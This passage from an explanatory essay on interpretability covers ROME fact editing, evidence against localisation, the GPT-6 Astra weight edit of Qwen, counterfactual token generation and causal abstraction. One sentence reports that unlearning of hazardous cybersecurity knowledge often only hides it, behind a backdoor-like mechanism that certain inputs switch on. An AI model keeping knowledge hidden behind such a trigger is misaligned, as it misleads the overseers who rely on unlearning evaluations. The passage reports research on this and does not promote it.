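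To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method needs three ingredients:

- The key $k$ stands for the subject. The researchers put 50 short random texts before "The Space Needle", read the activations just before $W$ at the last token of the name, and average them.
- The value $v$ stands for the new fact. They search for an output of the layer that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a".
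- The matrix $C = KK^T$ summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, where each column of $K$ is one key. They estimate it from Wikipedia text.

If the columns of $V$ are the values that belong to the keys in $K$, the new matrix $W'$ should disturb the old pairs as little as possible while storing the new one exactly:

$$\min_{W'} \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v$$

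The derivation assumes that the original matrix already minimises this error without the constraint, so that $WKK^T = VK^T$. With the constraint, the method of Lagrange multipliers adds a term with an unknown vector $L$, giving $W'KK^T = VK^T + Lk^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(W' - W)C = Lk^T$. Since $C$ is symmetric,

$$W' = W + L(C^{-1}k)^T$$

Multiplying by $k$ and setting $W'k = v$ then determines $L$:

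$$L = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. The added matrix is a column times a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix, so the edit can change the layer's output only along the direction $L$, by an amount that depends on the key.

A case with two dimensions shows what this does to other facts. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, $W = \text{diag}(2,1)$, $k = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,3)$. The layer currently maps $k$ to $(2,0)$, so $L = (0,3) - (2,0) = (-2,3)$, and

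$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited layer maps $k$ to $(0,3)$, as intended. It still maps the key $(0,1)$ to $(0,1)$, because that key is perpendicular to $k$. But a third key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, overlaps with $k$, so its output moves from $(1.2, 0.8)$ to $(0, 2.6)$. If this key belonged to another Seattle landmark, the model might now give the wrong location for that landmark too.

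The matrix $C$ is there to limit such damage. Suppose the layer's usual keys were nine copies of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and one each of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4.24 & 4.32 \\ 4.32 & 6.76 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.676 \\ -0.432 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same edit now moves the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ only to about $(1.02, 1.07)$. However, the output for the rare key $(0,1)$, which the first version left unchanged, becomes about $(1.28, -0.92)$. The formula limits changes to facts that are common in the sample text, but an edit can still damage an obscure one.

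### The results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to test edits. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to edit into the model, rewordings of that statement, and prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer remains correct. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these records. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the last shows how often it still gave the old answer a higher probability for a similar subject.

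| Method | The edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a second network that proposes weight changes | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. The other methods either failed to give the new fact when the prompt was reworded or also gave it for subjects whose answers should not have changed. ROME did equally well on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

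The scores compare only two candidate answers, so Meng and colleagues also had the models generate text. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had therefore affected more than the completion of a single sentence. It also led the model to produce made-up supporting details, which Meng and colleagues list as a limitation. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's texts consistent with the new fact more often than texts from the limited-training method, but found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

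Finally, they tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly where the tracing effects had been strongest. They concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores such facts.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

The results of tracing and editing agreed when averaged across facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether they also agreed for individual facts. If tracing shows that a model recalls one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact and editing layer 17 for the second.

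The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. The traces for many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, but edits within that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were if anything slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

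Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict an edit's success. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The last comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the final one, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Stronger evidence comes from the paper's other experiments, which erased or reinforced facts instead of replacing them, and used other editing methods. In those, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average, so there was much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. It helped most when the edit had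 to restore the right answer on the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task with no practical value.

Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. Suppose four middle layers each add 2 points to the logit for "Seattle". An edit to a fifth layer that adds 12 points to "Paris" will change the answer, even if that layer had contributed nothing to "Seattle". The edit shows that the layer *can* determine the answer, while tracing is used to find which states carried the answer in the unedited model.

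*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) made a similar point about truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and steered them to make its answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, steering the selected heads worked much better than steering random ones. Most people would have taken this as good evidence that the selected heads were special.

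But the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so the method may have found poor vectors for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With the selected heads, the edit improved the answers about as much as training the output matrices of all the attention layers. With 16 random heads, it was often just as good. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and editing any one of five was enough, though none of the five had stood out in the probes.

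Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. This seems right for edits that researchers optimise to produce the behaviour, because optimisation can reach the output by any route, including ones the model never uses. It is less clear for an edit derived from a hypothesis and then tested on new cases. ROME falls between the two, because its formula comes from a hypothesis about memory but an optimiser chooses $v$. Wang and Veitch also studied truthfulness and attention heads, whereas ROME edits single facts in MLP layers.

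One can defend Meng and colleagues on the grounds that a localised effect can be real without being the only one. When restoring a state brings back "Seattle", that state carried information about the Space Needle that the rest of the network could use. A successful edit elsewhere does not change this, since an outcome can have many causes by Woodward's definition. The later work undermines the stronger claims that the fact is in only one place, or that the strongest trace marks the best layer to edit. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens.

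MLP layers can store facts as keys and values. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct fact-storing MLP layers from a formula, without any training, and a transformer block can use them to recall facts. Because they built the layers, they know exactly how the facts are stored and can edit them without retraining. They also show that such a layer needs only about as many parameters as information theory requires, a rate that earlier studies had observed in trained language models. This makes it more plausible that trained models store facts the same way, although they could reach that rate by another mechanism.

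### Reversed, reworded and implied facts

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris will often neither place it in France nor list it among the sights of Paris. A person who came to believe that it was in Paris would do both. Meng and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, which is that their edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits.

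This is because the formula attaches the new value to the key for "The Space Needle". When a prompt begins with Seattle, the model has to produce that name without having read it. The edit carries over much more easily to rewordings that keep the name, since they produce nearly the same key.

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested whether edits carried over to reversed relations and synonyms. For example, if an edit changes a person's field of work to linguistics, the model should also describe that person as a linguist. ROME's edits often failed both tests. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP weights store patterns in how words follow one another, and that calling these patterns knowledge is an oversimplification. In support, they found that methods designed to edit facts could also change grammatical behaviour, such as whether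 a determiner agrees with its noun.

Editing methods have even more trouble with the facts that an edit implies. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark of 5,000 edits, with questions about what should follow from each edit and what should stay the same. The methods tested, including ROME, usually changed the target fact but did not consistently change its consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the weight edits. Since the models could infer many of the consequences from a fact in the prompt, the failures probably come from how the edits inserted the fact and not only from the models' reasoning.

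Edits can also damage facts that they should leave alone. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial world whose entities are related in regular ways, so that one fact has consequences for others. The trained model's activations reflected this structure, which helped it infer facts it had not seen. Editing a single fact distorted the structure, even for entities the edit was not about, and made the model worse at recall and inference. The researchers also found similar distortions in pretrained Llama and Mamba models. In the artificial world, they know every consequence of an edit, but its facts are much more orderly than real facts about landmarks or physicists.

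*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Yang and colleagues, traces much of the gap between these failures and the high published success rates to how researchers ran the tests. Many used teacher forcing, which means they supplied the correct beginning of the answer at every step. If the new answer is "New South Wales", such a test gives the model "New South" and checks whether it predicts "Wales". The test also stops when the answer is complete, so it misses cases where the model would have gone on to give the old answer. When Yang and colleagues let the models write their answers unaided, on questions from ordinary question-answering datasets, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods they tested failed almost completely.

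ROME was never meant as a practical tool for large numbers of edits, so the last result hardly counts against it. The weak results for single edits matter more, because an edit that works only on prompts of one form, with part of the answer supplied, has changed something much narrower than a stored fact.

A new answer after an edit doesn't show where the old fact was stored, and attempts to delete dangerous knowledge have a similar problem. Unlearning methods train a model to forget some material, and developers usually judge their success by whether the model now fails questions about it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some seem to work like a backdoor, a mechanism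 that certain inputs switch on. A wrong answer after a change to the weights therefore doesn't show that the fact is gone.

### Facts spread over many neurons

If many layers can store a fact, one would like to examine the separate pieces. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. This vector is a column of the matrix $W$ that ROME edits. Researchers long considered single neurons too confusing to study because the same neuron often responds to unrelated texts.

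Recent results are more encouraging. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Small sets of neurons encode steps such as mapping a city to its state, and changing these neurons changes the model's answer.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons. Shone and Dunlap, who reported this in November 2026 as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, describe recall as running along several paths, each of which a person can interpret. It should therefore be possible in principle to list what a model draws on when it recalls the Space Needle's location.

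Looking at what a neuron adds to the output, and not only at what makes it fire, made this possible. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron seems to combine software with scripture if only its inputs are considered, but its output is the same in both cases.

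The example also suggests one source of side effects. An experimenter who rewrote this neuron's vector to give the password cracker a new name could also affect the model's answer about who wrote the Gospel. Such overlaps between unrelated facts may be common, since there are many more facts than first names.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This bears on the dispute about location. Hase and colleagues had thought it would be surprising if many layers could store the same fact, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. If "John" means nearly the same thing wherever a neuron adds it, it is much less surprising that edits in the "wrong" layer succeed.

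How readable this makes larger models is uncertain. Tigges and colleagues had tested only one model when they measured how few neurons are enough. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same small rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but a person checking an explanation still has to read all of them.

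### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) brought a claim about weight editing to a much larger audience. Takehi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write neural network weights.

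The low starting score had a simple cause. On 93% of the problems, the unedited model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used Astra's published logs to reconstruct how it dealt with this:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went round in circles.
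2. It ran them through Qwen and subtracted the average activations for the productive texts from those for the repetitive ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a "loop direction" $u$.
3. In two MLP layers, it changed columns $w_j$ of the output matrix according to how strongly each one pushes along $u$:

$$w_j \rightarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u^T w_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a column no longer pushes towards looping. With $\alpha = 6$, a column that added $a$ along $u$ now adds $-5a$, so it pushes away from looping whenever it is active. Astra's final edit used $\alpha = 6$ on 64 columns in each layer. This raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 55%, while a control with a random direction reached 12.5%.

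Since every column changes by a multiple of $u$, the edit to each layer is again a rank-one matrix, $\Delta W = uv^T$, where $v$ now lists the multiple for each column. When the layer receives activations $h$, the edit adds

$$\Delta W h = (v \cdot h)\,u$$

This is steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. ZhiW (2026) reports this equivalence on behalf of a team at UC San Diego in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. The team argues that Astra acted like a clever researcher using known techniques, and that its real contribution was building the direction from short invented texts, which worked substantially better than Qwen's own output. Astra's prompt also contained the suggestion that looping might be the problem, but no instructions for fixing it.

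The same algebra applies to ROME, whose edit adds the direction $L$ with strength $(C^{-1}k)^T h$. ROME's key is chosen to respond to one subject, while Astra's columns respond whenever the model is looping. In both cases, editing the weights gives no better evidence about mechanism than making the equivalent change to the activations.

Another choice of weights also worked. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for $v$ with linear programming, a standard optimisation method that looks for the smallest change that pushes looping tokens away from $u$ and leaves productive ones nearly untouched. The table shows his runs on the same problems.

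| Edit | Weights changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own loops | 16,271 | 47.8% |

An eighth as many changes had the same effect. As with the attention heads for truthfulness, the success of Astra's edit does not show that looping is located in the columns it changed.

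*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that the original post combines two kinds of experiment, so the claim about reading weights also needs qualifying. Astra worked directly from raw numbers to identify the game that a small network had learned to play, but the networks in that experiment had at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model up to 50 times on batches of problems or texts.

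The edit does suggest why Qwen scored so badly. Looping seems to have been an obstacle to mathematics that the model could already do, since stopping the loops raised the score. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) supports this with a different intervention. It reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model, with its "thinking" mode switched off, scored 44–52% with the same token limit. On Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

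## What one particular sampled answer would have been

Astra's edit raised Qwen's average score, but this doesn't settle whether a particular failed answer would have been right if Astra had edited the weights beforehand. Running the edited model on the same problem produces a new answer using both different weights and new random numbers to choose each token.

Resampling has the same limit. In Pearl's terms, these experiments answer questions about interventions, while a question about one failed answer is a counterfactual.

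### Keeping the random draws fixed

Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps, which *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the unobserved factors, in this case the random noise, from what actually happened.
2. Make the change.
3. Recompute the outcome with the changed system and the same noise.

For a language model, this requires writing the random choice of a token as a fixed rule plus noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use a rule known as the Gumbel-max trick. For every token $i$ in the vocabulary, the program draws a noise value $g_i$, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_i$, and picks the token with the highest total:

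$$t = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With noise of this shape, called Gumbel noise, each token is chosen with probability exactly $p_i$. Once the noise is known, the probabilities determine which token is chosen.

Usually nobody has recorded the noise used to sample a text, but the text narrows down what it could have been, because each chosen token must have had the highest total of log-probability and noise. At each position, the researchers' algorithm draws a plausible winning total, draws the other tokens' totals from values below it, and subtracts the log-probabilities to get the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating this can give several counterfactual texts.

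Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, independently developed a similar method. They save the state of the random number generator at each token, so they can reproduce the noise exactly instead of inferring it. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, reaches for its gold and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. The story diverged after a few words when the model sampled with new noise. When it reused the saved noise, the story followed the original until the captain sighted the island, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

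### Three tokens and two ways to draw one

Suppose a model gives the tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program draws B. If some change had made the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which token would the program have drawn?

Under the Gumbel-max rule, the answer is always B. The change multiplies B's probability by 1.67, C's by 1.5 and A's by 0.4. In logarithms, B's total rises by 0.51, C's rises by 0.41 and A's falls by 0.92. B already had the highest total and gains the most, so its total is still the highest whatever the noise was.

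A program can also draw a token with a single random number $U$ between 0 and 1, by laying intervals end to end in the order A, B, C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| After the change | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |

Since the program drew B, $U$ was between 0.5 and 0.8. Values up to 0.7 still give B, but values from 0.7 to 0.8 now give C, so B becomes C a third of the time. This result depends on the order of the tokens, which is arbitrary. If B were listed first, the answer would always stay B.

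The next table gives the counterfactual for each token the program might have drawn. The last column shows what happens if the program instead draws again with new noise.

| Drawn before the change | Gumbel-max | Intervals in the order A, B, C | New draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50% of runs) | A 40%, B 39%, C 21% | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 50%, C 30% |
| B (30% of runs) | B 100% | B 67%, C 33% | A 20%, B 50%, C 30% |
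| C (20% of runs) | B 3%, C 97% | C 100% | A 20%, B 50%, C 30% |
| Average over all runs | A 20%, B 50%, C 30% | A 20%, B 50%, C 30% | A 20%, B 50%, C 30% |

The averages are identical, so no number of runs before and after the change could show which column is right. The aspirin trial had the same problem. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) and Ravfogel and colleagues describe the problem for causal models in general.

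### Reasons for choosing Gumbel noise

The usual argument for Gumbel noise comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), which proposes a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, an outcome may switch from B to C only if the change raises C's probability by a larger factor than B's. The interval method violates it in the example, because it sometimes switches from B to C even though B's probability rose by the larger factor. The Gumbel-max rule always satisfies the condition when the program samples from the full vocabulary, but Chatzi and colleagues note that it may not when the program considers only the most likely tokens, as many programs do.

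Ravfogel and colleagues have a second argument, based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice. In this model, each option has a fixed score plus its own independent noise, and the option with the highest total wins. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise makes this model reproduce the softmax probabilities. But the argument assumes that each token has its own independent noise, which is not the case in the interval method. The researchers describe their choice of Gumbel noise as an appeal to precedent, which seems right.

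Other rules also satisfy stability. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing among rules by a measurable goal, such as the lowest variance when estimating a treatment's effect. This is sensible for estimating averages with fewer samples, but it gives no reason to think the chosen rule is right about a single case.

### Side effects of editing, steering and instruction tuning

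Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of changes to a model. The method suits this task well because it reuses the original sampling noise, so a change that doesn't affect the model's probabilities returns the original sentence exactly. With new noise, even an unchanged model would produce a different sentence.

The researchers used MEMIT, the successor to ROME, to edit GPT-2 XL so that one copy placed the Louvre in Rome and another placed koalas in New Zealand. They also steered models towards honesty, or towards writing female rather than male biographies, and compared Llama 3 8B with a version further trained to follow instructions. For each altered model, the original model generated 500 texts, each continuing the first five words of a random Wikipedia sentence for up to 25 tokens. The researchers then computed what the altered model would have generated instead.

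The MEMIT edits were the most precise, with a normalised edit distance (the share of the text that must change to turn one version into the other) of 10–15%. The researchers also published the same five randomly chosen prompts for every model. Each MEMIT edit left four of the five texts unchanged, while steering and instruction tuning changed all five. Five texts is a very small sample, but the contrast agrees with the ranking in the full experiment.

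The changes could be odd. GPT-2 XL originally wrote that a moth was native to Mexico and Central America, but with the edit about koalas, it placed the moth in Switzerland and Italy.

Edit distance can exaggerate a side effect. A tiny change in the probabilities can change one token, and the rest of the sentence may then differ because the model is continuing from a different text. Instruction tuning is meant to change how a model writes in general, so a large edit distance after tuning is not a fault.

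In a second test, the researchers took 75 texts that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. With the edit, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The 45.4% probably overstates how often the edit failed, partly because three of the 13 prompts already contained "Paris". The Gumbel-max rule also makes a token more likely to recur once the program has drawn it, so a new run of the edited model would probably mention Paris less often.

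Other details changed along with the city. In one text, the Louvre was founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre before the edit, and in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian after it. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such changes as evidence that the edit was not minimal. But a museum in Rome might well have had a different founder, and failing to carry over to related facts is a flaw in an edit, as discussed in the previous section. Some of these changes may therefore be what a good edit should produce.

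### When the same token means something else

A rule that favours the original tokens can give strange results when their meaning depends on context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which a model sees a bear and picks option 2, to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had seen a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely, so hiding from the bear counts as evidence that the model would have faced the lion.

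The method first classifies what the action meant, for instance as cautious or brave. It then favours actions in the new scene that fit this meaning. This requires only samples from the model, but someone has to decide which meanings matter.

Both methods were tested on 250 biographies by GPT-2 XL, with the model steered from male to female. Reusing the noise for each token changed the person's most probable profession in 40% of cases. The method that preserves meaning, with professions as the meaning to preserve, changed it in 4%. That method was designed to keep professions the same, so the 4% does not show that steering leaves them alone. Both figures describe the same steering of the same model, so the size of its side effect on a particular biography depends partly on how one defines the counterfactual.

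### Causal models without hidden noise

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (first released in 2025 and published at a knowledge representation conference in 2026), Sander Beckers of University College London objects to the Gumbel method, mainly because it favours outputs close to the actual one. This makes counterfactual explanations harder to find, because they require a clearly different output.

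Beckers also questions what the Gumbel method describes. Real programs use pseudo-random numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value such as the time. Taken literally, a question about what a model would have answered to another prompt could therefore have different answers on different days. Beckers concludes that such details are irrelevant to what people mean by a language model, which is a set of probabilities. The Gumbel method describes neither the actual program nor the probabilities alone, because it includes a sampler in the causal model but lets the researcher choose which one.

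In his nondeterministic causal models, each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes, and there is no hidden noise to infer. An actual run shows what those causes produced on that occasion, but nothing about what other causes would have produced. In a language model, every new token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. If the prompt had been $x^*$ instead of $x$, every token would have had different causes, so the actual output $y$ provides no information about the counterfactual output $Y^*$:

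$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y, X = x, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*)$$

One therefore just runs the model on the new prompt, as in the table's "new draw" column. The run shows what the model *might* have written, and according to Beckers there is no hidden fact about what it *would* have written. He leaves changes to the model's parameters to future work, so his proof does not yet cover edits like Astra's.

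The drawback of this simplicity is that an irrelevant change has the same effect as a relevant one. In one of his examples, a variable takes one of 1,000 equally likely values, and changing its cause doesn't alter these probabilities. His basic account gives a 0.1% chance that the same value would have come up, while stability makes it certain. Many people would say that an irrelevant change would have made no difference, which favours stability. But if the draw is truly random and happens after the change, it's hard to say what would have made it come out the same way.

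When a task calls for stability, Beckers can add it to his account by excluding the outcomes it forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. He argues that this is cleaner than Gumbel noise, which adds further assumptions. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the program picks the second, and the change makes the probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Rescaling gives 40% and 60% for the first and third options, but the Gumbel-max rule gives 35% and 65%, a shift for which Beckers sees no motivation.

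Pona and colleagues require the counterfactuals from any well-defined method to average out to the changed model's own probabilities. Gumbel-max and Beckers's basic account meet this requirement, but his stable version does not. In the example with three tokens, the stable version keeps B as B, turns C into B 62.5% of the time and redraws A from the changed model's probabilities. The average is 10% A, 67.5% B and 22.5% C, whereas the changed model's probabilities are 20%, 50% and 30%.

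### When comparing probabilities is enough

Most questions about a change concern rates, such as whether it makes refusals more common. Comparing the probabilities before and after the change, or estimating them from many runs, is enough to answer these questions. This requires no assumption about the sampling noise, and anyone who can send the model text can do it. Beckers's basic account suits this kind of work, including the search for counterfactual explanations of commercial models.

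Reusing the noise can still save computation, because the two sets of runs then differ less by chance. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and ran the model again with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. This bias was not visible in the original records, though enough runs with new noise should also have shown the average effect. Reusing the noise has a clearer advantage for comparing two texts word by word, as in the tests for side effects, or for letting a user change one word of an answer and keep most of the rest.

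The probabilities can sometimes settle a question about a single run. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time when the prompt contains a certain sentence, and 2% of the time when it doesn't. However the noise works, the model can refuse both with and without the sentence in at most 2% of runs. If the model refused with the sentence present, the chance that it would also have refused without it is at most 0.02/0.95, or about 2%. With the randomness switched off, the answer is certain, because the same prompt always gives the same output. In the example with three tokens, the probabilities alone are consistent with B staying B always, never or some of the time, so a claim about what that run would have produced has to include an assumption about the noise.

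## How many explanations fit the same interventions

Several accounts of what a network computes can fit the results of the same experiments on its activations, just as several assumptions about sampling noise can fit the same probabilities. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the evidence. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation of the same type passes the same tests.

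### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a small network always adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, correctly. It might add $a$ and $b$ first and then $c$, or it might start with $b$ and $c$. The sum is the same either way, so we can't tell from the outputs which method the network uses.

Researchers test such hypotheses with causal abstraction. They write the hypothesis as an algorithm with named variables, here $S = a + b$ followed by $S + c$, and pair each variable with a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds on this idea to define when a brain or neural network carries out a given computation.

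A 2022 blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, *Faithful, Interpretable Model Explanations via Causal Abstraction*, explains the test with an adder of this kind. The basic step is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a precise prediction attached:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and store the activation of the neuron paired with $S$. If the hypothesis is right, this activation stands for 9.
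2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but overwrite that neuron with the stored activation.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives 9 + 3 = 12, and check whether the network also outputs 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but two other hypotheses predict the same output. If the neuron held $b + c$, the swap would insert 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. If it held $a + c$, the swap would insert 10, and 10 + 2 is 12. The predictions match because each number in (4, 5, 6) is three higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any pair adds six. With (1, 3, 5) in place of (1, 2, 3), as in the blog post, the three hypotheses predict 14, 12 and 13. The number of explanations that fit the results therefore depends on which swaps the experimenter tries.

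Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[N(x_i;\, h \leftarrow h(s_i)) = A(x_i;\, S \leftarrow S(s_i))\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network's output on input $x_i$ after the experimenter replaces the state $h$ with its value on another input $s_i$, and $A$ is the algorithm's output after the same replacement of $S$. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have a low IIA, which would mean it reaches its answers by some method other than the algorithm.

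### Searching for a variable spread over several neurons

The test assumes that the experimenter knows where to look. In practice a variable may be mixed with others across many neurons. Suppose two neurons in an adder hold

$$h_1 = 0.6\,S + 0.8\,c, \qquad h_2 = -0.8\,S + 0.6\,c$$

and the network outputs $1.4\,h_1 - 0.2\,h_2$, which equals $S + c$. Copying the first neuron's activation from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives 14.4, and copying the second gives 6.6. Neither is 12, although the sum $a + b$ is there. If the experimenter first rotates the two activations so that one axis measures $S$, swaps only that coordinate and then rotates back, the output is 12.

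Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. For a rotation matrix $R$, the altered state is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(P\,R\,h(s) + (I - P)\,R\,h(x)\big)$$

where $P$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and $I - P$ keeps the rest. The search adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

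Geiger and colleagues successfully applied this method to a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. The correct answer is "yes" for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, and also for a pair of different shapes and a pair of different faces. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. No group of neurons corresponded to these steps, but a rotation of one hidden layer revealed them.

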